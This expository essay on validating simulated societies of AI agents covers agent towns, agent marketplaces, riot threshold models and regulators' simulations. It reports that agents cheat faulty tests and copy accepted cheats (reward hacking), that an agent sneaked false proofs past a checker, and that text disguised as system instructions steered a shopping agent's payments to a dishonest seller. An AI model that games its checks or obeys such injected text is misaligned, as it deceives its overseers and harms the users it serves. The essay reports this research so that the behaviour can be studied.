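Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town from the published material because the original software isn't public. They used only Grok agents. Every agent ran out of energy and died in the first two trial runs, so they added paid work. Three further runs under identical rules produced between 0 and 33 crimes and left between two and seven agents alive. In a later study, they increased the rewards for crime, choosing the smallest increase they tried that produced at least ten crimes per simulated day. With that increase, an agent named Anchor committed 90% of the crimes.

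This study doesn't independently confirm the original results, because the team adjusted the town until it resembled the violent Grok one, used a newer Grok model, and has its own product to promote. But the adjustments can't explain why runs with identical rules turned out so differently. The study also shows that a designer can more or less choose the crime rate. Even an agent cast as a troublemaker may commit few crimes. Anchor committed only 3 in Emergence AI's mixed town, where it ran on Gemini.

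### How cheating spreads

A much simpler artificial world supports firmer conclusions about how agents influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code that merely produced the answer the faulty test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

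Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent and counting it again in each round. In most experiments, an agent could read a shared record of its teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table gives some results for the model he used most, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, from several experiments with slightly different set-ups.

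| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

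The comparison between the last two rows is especially useful because the agents had the same rule, kind of problem and warning. The main difference was whether the system appeared to approve of the cheat. In Emergence World, by contrast, the towns differed in thousands of ways after the first day, any of which might have caused a later crime. Vaid repeated most conditions at least 84 times and preregistered the experiments, recording his predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. Preregistration made it harder to present a striking result afterwards as the one he had been looking for.

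Vaid also traced some of the cheating to one sentence in the agents' instructions. In an early experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Their instructions said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated. Approval can't fully explain the copying, because many agents also copied rejected cheats. An agent can also learn from a teammate's cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

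For a larger test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Imitation may not explain all of this, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

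Because the experimenters planted the first cheat, the experiments reveal a lot about how cheating spreads but little about how often it begins. Agents were also more likely to copy cheats written by other agents (48 of 84 cases) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84). A tester who plants misbehaviour that no agent would have produced may therefore underestimate how far agents' own misbehaviour would spread.

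The results for one model also may not hold for another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is some evidence that not every model will pick up bad habits from other agents. But Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may change with the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and an agent in a shop or a hospital might respond differently to a colleague's misconduct.

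### A market run by agents

Researchers can also build an artificial world that has a correct answer, unlike a simulated town. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market created at Microsoft where some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. A shopping agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

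For each purchase, the researchers calculate

customer's benefit = value × fit − price.

The value is twice what the order would cost on average. The fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a customer wants tacos from a restaurant with parking, and the tacos cost $12 on average, so the order is worth $24. If the agent finds a suitable restaurant that charges $11, the customer gains $13. If it pays $11 to a restaurant without parking, the customer loses $11. Because the researchers invented all the menus and prices, they can find the best possible purchase for each customer and measure how far the agents fall short.

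When the search system offered only the three best matches, some models came close to this limit. They did worse with ordinary searches, and as the list of results grew from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60–100% of the time, often 10 to 30 times as often as the third, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its food.

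Some businesses also tried to manipulate the shopping agents, for example with invented awards or text disguised as system instructions. These tactics almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the disguised instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business.

Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported how much the results varied, but they did not compare their market with a real one. The simulated agents do not learn from earlier purchases, and the models are now old. The preference for the first offer may also depend on how offers arrive. A real marketplace could collect them for a minute and show them all at once. The simulation is therefore more useful for comparing market designs before anyone builds them than for predicting how much customers will lose.

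### Agents in real use

Real groups of agents now exist, some of them large. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February 2026, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *The Moltbook Files* (2026) treats it as a real-world deployment of hundreds of thousands of agents and considers simulated societies its closest predecessors. Unlike in those simulations, no researcher designed Moltbook's social structure, as *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) points out.

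Agents on Moltbook do not seem to have built anything like the Claude town, whose residents added 32 articles to their constitution. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that no agent stayed influential for long and that the community reached no stable consensus, and attributed this to a lack of shared memory. The contrast may be due to design, since Emergence World gave ten agents a town hall and a constitution that required them to take part in public life, while Moltbook is a forum.

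Moltbook is also poor reference data because some of its "agents" may be people. *Let There Be Claws* describes the checks on who ran an account as weak or absent. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days and found mostly shallow conversation and repeated templates. Its author could not verify that agents had written all of the text.

Smaller projects have better records of who was acting. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe AI Village, in which agents from several developers have pursued real-world goals for more than a year with a shared chat and internet access. They also describe Project Deal, in which Anthropic's Claude agents closed 186 deals in one week, buying and selling real goods for 69 of the company's employees. Employees with stronger models got better results, and those with weaker ones didn't notice they were doing worse.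 Customers' results also depended heavily on the model in Magentic Marketplace, but Project Deal had no known best outcome to measure the loss against.

The closest real parallel to Vaid's experiments comes from Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent, working on mathematical proofs, found a way to get false proofs past the checker. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for good techniques. Nobody had planted this cheat, so the case supports Vaid's account of how an accepted violation spreads. The percentages are not comparable, because the 14% refers to the whole group, while Vaid's 94% refers only to agents that had seen an accepted cheat.

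It is also harder to identify causes in real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses one in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board, but the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

None of these studies compares a simulated society of agents with a real one on the same measure. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) uses the same measures to compare Moltbook, a real society of agents, with human social networks. It found that Moltbook's total activity grew with its size much as activity does in human networks, but that Moltbook was at or near the extremes on other measures. To test whether a simulation can predict what agents will do, someone could run Project Deal again in a simulated market, with the same models and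 goods, and compare the prices.

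## Why group behaviour resists validation

If someone reran Project Deal in a simulated market and got different prices, the simulated agents might be inaccurate, or they might be accurate copies in a market that developed differently by chance. Matching prices would also be hard to interpret, because very different agents can arrive at the same price. Evaluators of flight simulators rarely have these doubts, because an aircraft's behaviour is so repeatable.

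### A riot that depends on one person

A small error in simulating individuals can become a large error in simulating the group. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

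Suppose someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The replacement raises the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51.

An evaluator who compared the two crowds person by person would find 99 exact matches and one error of a single point. Any reasonable tolerance would allow that error, yet the prediction for the crowd would be wrong by 99 people. Tolerances work for aircraft because a little too much thrust makes the simulator a little too fast. In a crowd, a small error may change nothing or almost everything, so a simulated society can behave differently from the real one even when every agent matches within tolerance.

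Granovetter's rule for any crowd is

share rioting next = share of people whose threshold is at or below the share rioting now.

If 60% are rioting, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will be rioting at the next step. The riot stops growing when the share already rioting equals the share whose thresholds have been met. Evenly spaced thresholds are an artificial case, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. As the standard deviation (the spread around the average) increased, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. Someone who estimated the standard deviation as 12 when it was 12.5 could expect about six rioters and get nearly 100.

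The connections between people also matter. Suppose a man with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd where 48 of 100 people are rioting. If he counted everyone equally, he would stay out. But he has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. The weighted share of rioters is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins. A simulated society therefore needs the right connections as well as the right agents. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* argues that the order in which agents act and the information each one receives can determine the results, although researchers often treat both as technical details.

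The same problem arises in Vaid's experiments, where agents rarely cheated until they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, so the first cheat matters most. If each agent has a 7% chance of cheating, the rate Vaid found for agents working alone, a team of ten that start independently has a 52% chance of at least one cheat. If the true rate is 3%, the team's chance is 26%. An error of 4 percentage points in a test of single agents would therefore roughly double the forecast for the team.

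### How randomness can help

Granovetter's people are unnaturally rigid. Someone with a threshold of 2 will wait for ever beside a single rioter. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people act on impulse or hesitate, and let rioters go home. They replaced the fixed threshold with a probability:

chance of rioting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.2 × (threshold − percentage rioting))).

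When nobody is rioting, a person with a threshold of 10 has a 12% chance of starting, and a person with a threshold of 25 has less than a 1% chance. Averaged over all situations, people act against their thresholds about 3% of the time.

Macy and Evtushenko drew the thresholds for many crowds of 100 people from the bell curve at its most sensitive point. With fixed thresholds, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and hardly anyone did in the rest. With the added randomness, everyone was rioting within 25 steps in practically every crowd. When the riot stalls, someone soon joins before their threshold is reached, and it starts spreading again.

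This is the best answer to Granovetter's example, and it probably applies to AI agents, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. There is also some evidence that groups of AI agents can tolerate small disturbances. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, giving agents the same information in a different form shifted their behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons. But in one of those 8, listing two possible actions in the opposite order reduced a model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

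The randomness also raised the share of crowds that rioted from a quarter to nearly all. An evaluator would therefore have to measure how erratic the agents are as well as what they usually do. Macy and Evtushenko also found that randomness made some crowds less predictable. These crowds had too few instigators to riot when thresholds were fixed, but with randomness a chance outburst sometimes started a riot. A group of agents like this could pass many tests before a riot occurred.

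### Eight histories of the same songs

Even with a perfect copy of every individual, we might not be able to predict what the group will do. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, showed this with real people in an experiment known as Music Lab. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands, which 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download.

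Some participants chose songs without knowing what anyone else had chosen. The experimenters randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", in which they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. If a song's success depended only on its appeal, the eight worlds would have ended with much the same song rankings.

Songs did not do equally well in every world. Those most popular with people who saw no download counts rarely did badly, and those least popular with them rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The researchers measured a song's unpredictability by comparing its share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaging the differences. If a song gets 2%, 4% and 9% in three worlds, the differences are 2, 5 and 7 points, and its unpredictability is 4.7 points. The average over all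 songs was higher in the worlds with visible counts than between random halves of the group that saw none. It rose further when the website listed the songs in order of popularity.

Salganik and colleagues concluded that no amount of extra information about the songs or the listeners could remove this uncertainty. A simulator of the website would therefore have no single correct chart to reproduce. Stalls pose a small version of this problem for the FAA, which is partly why it requires simulators to reproduce only the correct trend in a stall.

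Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 168,480 AI agents running on 13 models. Each agent looked at the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. When the agents couldn't see the counts, two groups of 720 running on the same model recommended the songs in almost the same proportions. When they could see them, recommendations diverged between worlds for every model.

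This is a problem for certifying agents one at a time. The agents were extremely consistent as a group when they worked separately, and more tests of that kind would not have revealed how much results could differ between their worlds. When the list put popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's own appeal did, for all 13 models.

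The eight models that do not reason at length before answering were on average more than twice as unpredictable as the people in Music Lab. The five reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people, and more capable models generally did better. The comparison with people is rough because people listened to the songs, while the agents only read the words. The comparison between agents with and without visible counts doesn't have this weakness.

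### Reality runs once

Weather forecasters also deal with a system in which small differences grow. They run their model many times from slightly different starting conditions and report a probability. They can't check a 30% chance of rain against one afternoon, but they can take a few hundred days with that forecast and see whether it rained on about 30% of them.

Suppose a tester runs a simulated society 1,000 times and the shops' agents end up fixing prices in 250 of the runs, so the forecast is 25%. To check it, the tester needs to know how often real markets of this kind end in price-fixing. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against a new case every day, but a society has only one history, as Salganik and colleagues point out.

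The outcome in a single market is weak evidence about a probability. One simulator might put the chance of price-fixing at 25% and another at 5%. If the real market stays honest, the first simulator gave that result a 75% chance and the second a 95% chance, so the result is little reason to prefer either. If 20 separate markets all stay honest, the first simulator gave that result a 0.3% chance and the second a 36% chance, so the first is almost certainly wrong.

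A single history can still expose a bad simulator. If the real market does something that happened in none of the 1,000 runs, the simulator has probably left out something important. But a tester needs many comparable groups to support a probability estimate. These may be easier to get with AI agents than with human societies, because a company can run the same agents in a hundred towns, or divide its customers at random into separate markets as Music Lab divided its listeners. The groups have to be independent, though. If every agent runs on the same model and receives the same faulty update, a hundred groups may provide little more evidence than one.

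### The right result for the wrong reason

Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, which scientists call equifinality. Prices in a market might settle at £20 because every agent sets its price from its costs, or because every agent copies the first price it sees. The two markets look alike until the cost of supplies doubles. The agents that use their costs then raise their prices, while the copiers keep theirs at £20 until another agent changes its price.

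*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares AI agents with people who had played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with their neighbours. In one version, 625 players each had four neighbours. Cooperation declined at first and then levelled off among both people and agents.

Individual agents, however, behaved differently from individual people. People cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average and agents in 29.1%, with standard deviations between players of 17.0 and only 6.9 percentage points respectively. In this version, agents that had just refused to cooperate also responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random improved parts of the match but did not correct the decision rules. The researchers had also picked this model as the closest of nine, so some of the agreement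 at group level comes from that selection.

In one case from the behavioural benchmark, the researcher's own explanation turned out to be wrong. Pairs of agents from a group of 24 repeatedly chose names from a list of ten until nearly all pairs agreed, seemingly without any real negotiation. When each agent then received the list in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably. The original agreement was real, but it arose partly from a shared preference for certain names that depended on how the names were presented.

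Zhao and colleagues warn against testing new rules in a simulation that only reproduces a pattern. A simulation that predicts prices well in an ordinary month may be useless for predicting whether a new tax would raise them.

### Asking for several patterns at once

Ecologists have long had to judge simulations of forests and animal populations that they cannot rerun in nature. One of their methods is pattern-oriented modelling, which requires a simulation to reproduce several known patterns at once, preferably some about individuals and some about the whole population. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) presents the method as a general strategy for working out how such systems are organised internally.

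The ecologists Railsback and Harvey used this approach to find out how trout choose where to feed. They tested three alternative rules in simulated trout and compared the results with six patterns seen in real fish, such as how they respond to predators or a shortage of food. Only the rule that balanced growth against the risk of dying reproduced all six. A wrong rule could have passed if they had checked only one pattern.

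A wrong model is less likely to match several patterns than one. If it has a 30% chance of matching any one pattern, and the patterns are unrelated, it has less than a 1% chance of matching four. Real patterns are usually related, so testing several of them helps less than this. In a market of agents, a tester could check the average price, the spread of prices between shops, the time prices take to follow a rise in costs, and how a single agent reacts when a rival undercuts it. The simulated players in the cooperation game would have passed a test of the group's overall trend but failed tests of the spread and of individual reactions.

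This method should suit AI agents particularly well because a company usually has a log of everything its agents did, whereas ecologists have to catch and tag fish to learn what individuals do. Matching several patterns doesn't prove that the simulated mechanism is right, but it rules out many wrong ones. The most convincing matches are to patterns that the builder did not use when adjusting the simulation.

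### What a certificate changes

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship measured under one policy may disappear under another, because people change their decisions when the policy changes. In the usual example, past figures in many countries showed lower unemployment in years of higher inflation, so a government might try to create jobs by letting inflation rise. But once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs tend to disappear. The past figures were accurate, but they came from a time when people did not expect the new policy.

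This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to a certificate for a society of agents. Suppose a regulator finds that shopping agents in a market make 1% of their purchases from dishonest sellers, and certifies the market on that basis. Customers then trust the agents with larger purchases, and shops dismiss the staff who used to check unusual orders. Dishonest sellers now have more to gain from studying the agents' weaknesses. The 1% figure could be correct when the certificate is issued and much too low a year later, even if nobody has changed the agents.

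*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes a simulation of how developers respond to a test once it exists, with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, funders and the media. Over 40 rounds, the developers learn from their scores which abilities each benchmark rewards, and invest accordingly. Customers' satisfaction depends on the abilities they need, so a developer can raise its score without satisfying them more. Keeping the test questions and their weighting private reduced the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers treat this result as a hypothesis to investigate, and it would face all the objections in this section if it were used as a forecast.

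Economists' usual answer to Lucas is to model how people make decisions, then recalculate what they would do under the new policy. A tester of AI agents can put the actual agents into a simulation of the new rules before those rules take effect, which no government can do with its citizens. But the test covers only the agents. Their owners, the customers and the dishonest sellers will also adapt, and most of them are people.

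Language models are a doubtful substitute for those people, because they may not respond sensibly to new incentives. The behavioural benchmark tested this with a game in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally, both players get nothing if the offer is rejected. In one variant, the player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so it made sense to refuse anything lower. Only the one model trained to reason set its minimum acceptable offer correctly. Two models moved their minimums part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear minimum.

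### Other agents, larger groups and longer runs

A validation covers a particular mix of agents, and an evaluator can't test every mix. With five models and ten different roles, there are 9,765,625 ways to assign a model to each role, and Emergence AI's mixed town tried one. Models are not interchangeable. In the cooperation game, the nine models produced markedly different levels of cooperation under identical rules, as did altered versions of the same model.

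The effect of size is just as hard to guess. Macy and Evtushenko repeated their experiment with crowds of 10 and 1,000, scaling the thresholds to match. With some randomness, all 1,000 people were rioting within 10 steps. In the crowds of ten, the share rioting still varied widely after 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. A tester who watched a few groups of ten in this model would conclude that riots were a matter of luck, and would not expect one every time in a larger crowd.

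Their calculation assumes that people respond to the percentage rioting. If people respond to the number instead, a larger group may reach a threshold much more easily, since five rioters are half of a group of ten but only 0.5% of a group of 1,000. A tester has to know which kind of threshold the agents have before extrapolating from a small group. Rare events also become common in large groups, so something that one agent does on average once in 3,000 years will happen roughly once a day among a million agents.

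Agreement between models and people may also fade over time. The behavioural benchmark included a game in which four players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a common fund. In the first round, the contributions from eight of eleven models were close enough to people's to pass, but by the end none were.

Music Lab shows the opposite risk, that a short test may miss a recovery. In the human experiment, later downloads followed the songs' own appeal more closely than earlier ones did in 15 of the 16 worlds with visible download counts. Hashemi and colleagues found no such consistent recovery among AI agents, though they note that it might still happen in a longer run. Agents standing in for people could therefore reproduce the early rush towards a mediocre song but not the later correction.

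### Some totals are predictable

Some social quantities are predictable despite these difficulties. *SocioVerse2* (2026) compares agents based on language models with conventional rule-based agents in several classic simulations. In a simulation of residential segregation, three language models matched the rule-based results about as closely as separate rule-based runs matched each other. Agreement was poorest in a simulation of opinions, even between rule-based runs. The measure there included the number of opinion groups left at the end, and a small disturbance can add or remove a whole group. A smoother measure, such as the average distance between opinions, might give a more stable result.

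Economists have tested some of their simulations on data that was not used to build them. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*, found that a detailed simulation of the Austrian economy could compete with standard forecasting models. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues ran an even clearer test during the first Covid lockdown, which they describe in *Forecasting the Propagation of Pandemic Shocks with a Dynamic Input-Output Model* (2022). They simulated British industries that used up their stocks, ordered supplies from one another and hired or dismissed workers according to fixed rules. In May 2020, they forecast that second-quarter output would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The official figure, published that August, was 22.1%. The Bank of England had published a scenario in which output fell by nearly 30%.

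This was an impressive forecast of an event without a close modern precedent, and the team published it before the result was known. Several things made it possible. The lockdown was a large shock, the team could estimate its immediate effects on each industry, and the forecast covered only a few months. The model's units were industries, so it did not have to predict individual people. National output also adds up millions of decisions, many of which cancel out. Production has physical limits that the spread of a rumour lacks, since a factory cannot sell parts that it hasn't made or bought. The team would still need a longer record of forecasts to show how often the model is right.

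### Three kinds of social quantity

How far a tester can validate a simulation depends on what it is supposed to predict. The table below sorts some quantities for a market of AI agents. The amounts of evidence are invented.

| Quantity | Real evidence | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of a common product next week | Thousands of sales in many markets | Validate |
| Share of agents that accept the first offer | Logs of individual purchases | Validate |
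| Differences in the leading seller's share between similar markets | 60 separate markets | Validate roughly |
| Chance that a market starts fixing prices within a year | 300 separate markets, no cases | Set an upper limit of about 1% |
| Most that one agent can lose in a day | A spending limit that the bank enforces | Set a firm upper limit |
| Which seller will dominate in five years | None yet | Explore possibilities |
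| Effect of a rule that nobody has tried | None | Explore possibilities |
| Behaviour of a million agents running on future models | None | Explore possibilities |

Validation is realistic for quantities that occur often, settle quickly and appear in many separate groups. Even then, the result holds only for a similar mix of agents under similar rules. The crowd and traffic simulations that regulators already accept mostly predict such quantities, for example how many people pass through a door each minute.

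For rare outcomes, a tester may be able to give only an upper limit on how often they happen. The 1% limit for price-fixing comes from the usual rule of 3 ÷ n for n cases without a failure, and it assumes that the 300 markets are independent and that someone would have noticed the price-fixing. A spending limit is much stronger evidence, because it works even if the simulation is wrong. If the bank refuses any payment that would take an agent's spending above £500 in a day, no cascade among the agents can make one of them spend more. The combined loss could still reach £5 million a day if ten thousand agents made the same mistake.

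A more detailed simulation cannot replace missing reference data. The behavioural benchmark's 9,115 runs led to a similar conclusion. Only the formation of shared conventions held up well when the set-up changed, and no finding was strong enough to apply to people. Simulations can still show what might go wrong and which early signs to watch for. Companies will produce some of the missing data as they deploy more agents, if they record what happens in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 before they try a million.

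## Simulated groups that regulators already accept

International rules require a shipyard to show, before it builds a ship for more than 36 passengers, that everyone on board could get off in time. The requirement covers ships built since 2020, and designers may do the evacuation analysis with a simulated crowd. Governments also rely on simulations of interacting people or machines when they plan roads, approve automated cars and regulate trading software, though they ask for very different evidence in each case.

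### Evacuating a ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, explains the method in its *Revised Guidelines on Evacuation Analysis for New and Existing Passenger Ships* (2016). Every simulated person has their own walking speed and reaction time. The guidelines set the mix of passengers, 40% of whom are over 50 and have impaired mobility. On a level floor, the slowest group walks at 0.37 to 0.61 metres per second and men under 30 at 1.11 to 1.85. Passengers start moving within 5 minutes of the alarm during the day and about 7 to 12 minutes after it at night.

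The designers simulate a night and a day evacuation with every escape route open. They then repeat both with part of a major staircase closed, or with extra people arriving from the next section of the ship. Each of the four scenarios normally needs at least 500 runs, because the people differ from run to run. The designers take the assembly time that 95% of the runs stay below, and the slowest scenario counts. The ship passes if

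1.25 × assembly time + ⅔ × time to board and launch the lifeboats ≤ 60 minutes.

The evacuation time limit is 80 minutes for large passenger ships other than car ferries, and 60 minutes for other passenger ships. The calculation adds 25% to the assembly time as a safety margin. Boarding and launching the lifeboats may take at most 30 minutes, and only two-thirds of that time counts because the two stages overlap. If they take the full 30 minutes, a ship with a 60-minute limit has 32 minutes for assembly. An assembly time of 28 minutes would bring the total to 55 minutes and pass, while 34 minutes would bring it to 62.5 and fail.

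The software has to pass 12 tests. In the first, one person walking at 1 metre per second must take 40 seconds to walk down a 40-metre corridor. In the fourth, 100 people leave a room through a door 1 metre wide. No more than 1.33 people per second may get through on average, so the room must take at least 75 seconds to empty. These tests detect programming errors, such as simulated people who walk through one another.

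The later tests cover crowd behaviour. In the eighth, a corridor 10 metres long and 2 metres wide connects two square rooms. One hundred people walk from the first room to the second, and the tester records when the last one arrives. The tester then repeats the run with 10, 50 and 100 people walking the other way at the same time. The first group should take longer as the opposing group grows, but the guidelines don't specify how much longer, so a program can pass whether the opposing group adds 5 seconds or 5 minutes.

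A comparison with real evacuations could show which program is closer to the truth. The guidelines describe this check but don't require it, because IMO considers the reliable data insufficient. An EU research project called SAFEGUARD had already tried to supply better data. The earlier figures for passengers' reaction times came from a single ship, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the project. SAFEGUARD ran five partly unannounced assembly drills at sea, on three ships with about 5,600 passengers in total (Galea, 2012). In IMO's *The SAFEGUARD validation data set and recommendations for updating MSC.1/Circ.1238* (2012), Canada then offered two sets of the results and proposed limits for how closely software should match them. The 2016 guidelines still left the numerical comparison out.

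A designer can therefore get a ship accepted using software that nobody has compared numerically with an evacuation. This is defensible because the aim, according to the guidelines, is only to measure the ship against standard scenarios, "rather than simulating an actual emergency". The scenarios leave out smoke, heat, the tilt of the ship and parents looking for their children. They assume the crew are already in position and passengers know the way. The results then depend mostly on the width of doors and stairs and on how fast people walk, which engineers have measured many times on land. The simulation can show that a staircase will become blocked, or that one layout is quicker than another, even if its times are wrong by several minutes.

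The factor of 1.25 is meant to cover omissions, but it can't cover every emergency. The Costa Concordia tilted heavily after hitting rocks off Italy in 2012, and its evacuation took about six hours. A passing result of 55 minutes does not predict how long such an evacuation would take.

### Traffic on a new road

Road planners have much better reference data, because they can count cars. In Britain, they follow the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* (2026). A planner who wants to know what a bypass would do first simulates the existing roads and compares the simulated traffic with counts. The usual measure is the GEH statistic, named after Geoffrey E. Havers, a London transport planner:

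GEH = √(2(M − C)² ÷ (M + C)),

where M is the modelled number of vehicles per hour and C is the counted number. If the model puts 1,100 vehicles an hour on a road where the planner counted 1,000, the GEH is √(2 × 100² ÷ 2,100), or about 3.1. The guidance asks for a value below 5 on more than 85% of the roads compared.

The GEH divides the error by the square root of the average of the two flows, so unlike a simple percentage, it is stricter on busy roads than on quiet ones. A 10% error gives a GEH of 1.0 on a road with 100 vehicles an hour but 9.8 on one with 10,000. Quiet roads get more leeway because small counts vary more in percentage terms. If vehicles arrive independently, a road that averages 100 an hour will often have 90 or 110. The square root is roughly the size of this random variation. The limit of 5 is therefore fairly generous, since it allows an error about five times as large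 as the typical random variation.

The limit of 5 only makes sense for vehicles per hour. If the same planner compared totals for a ten-hour day, 11,000 against 10,000, the GEH would rise from 3.1 to 9.8 even though the model was no worse. If someone used the same limit to compare purchases by AI agents, the simulation could pass or fail depending on whether they counted purchases by the hour or by the day.

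A bad model can also match traffic counts well. If the model has 200 too few cars on a bridge, the planner could match the count exactly by adding 200 imaginary commuters. But the model would then send those commuters along the proposed bypass too. The Department for Transport therefore tells planners not to significantly change the estimated trips just to meet the limits. They should accept a poorer match and report it. They also have to validate the model with data they did not use to adjust it.

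Some traffic models simulate every vehicle, with random differences in when drivers arrive and how fast they prefer to drive. The guidance suggests starting with at least 10 runs and forbids choosing only the favourable ones. Simulated journey times should be within both 15% and 60 seconds of the observed times. Both limits are needed because an error of 60 seconds can be a very large percentage of a short journey, and 15% of a long journey can be several minutes.

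Under the guidance, planners should not claim that a model is fit for purpose just because it meets all the limits, and a model that misses some of them may still be usable. The comparison covers today's roads, but drivers may respond to a new road by travelling at a different time or making extra trips. Planners need a separate model of demand to predict these changes, and today's counts can't fully test it. They can check the forecast once the road is open. National Highways, which runs England's motorways and main roads, usually evaluates its major projects about one year and five years after opening.

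### Automated cars

Regulators also accept simulated traffic as part of the evidence for approving automated cars. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which covers fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers test with simulations, on test tracks and on public roads, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of real tests that suit the vehicle's intended use. In one, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h. In another, the car turns right across the path of a dummy cyclist travelling at 15 km/h.

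There are too many combinations of speed, weather and other traffic to try all of them on a track. For the rest, the manufacturer has to show that the car would stay safe, and simulation is the obvious way to do so. Before the authority accepts simulated results, it has to assess the credibility of the simulation, which covers five properties:

- what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
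- how accurately it reproduces real data
- whether its data and calculations are sound
- what training its users need
- whether it suits this car and the conditions the car is designed for

The manufacturer must document the data behind the simulation, find out which inputs affect the results most, and keep every version that produced evidence for approval. If the simulation has random elements, the manufacturer must report how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly. The assessment ends by defining the range of conditions in which the simulation may count as evidence, much as flight simulator evaluators do.

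The main difference from the flight simulator rules is that the regulation contains no table of tolerances. Instead, the manufacturer proposes how closely the simulation must match reality and justifies the choice. This is reasonable because the tolerance needed depends on the situation. At 18 km/h, a simulated car that starts to brake a tenth of a second earlier than the real one stops half a metre sooner. That error matters far more if the real car stops 20 centimetres short of the pedestrian than if it stops 3 metres short. The disadvantage is that the manufacturer has the most to gain from a loose tolerance, so the authority needs to be able to challenge its justification.

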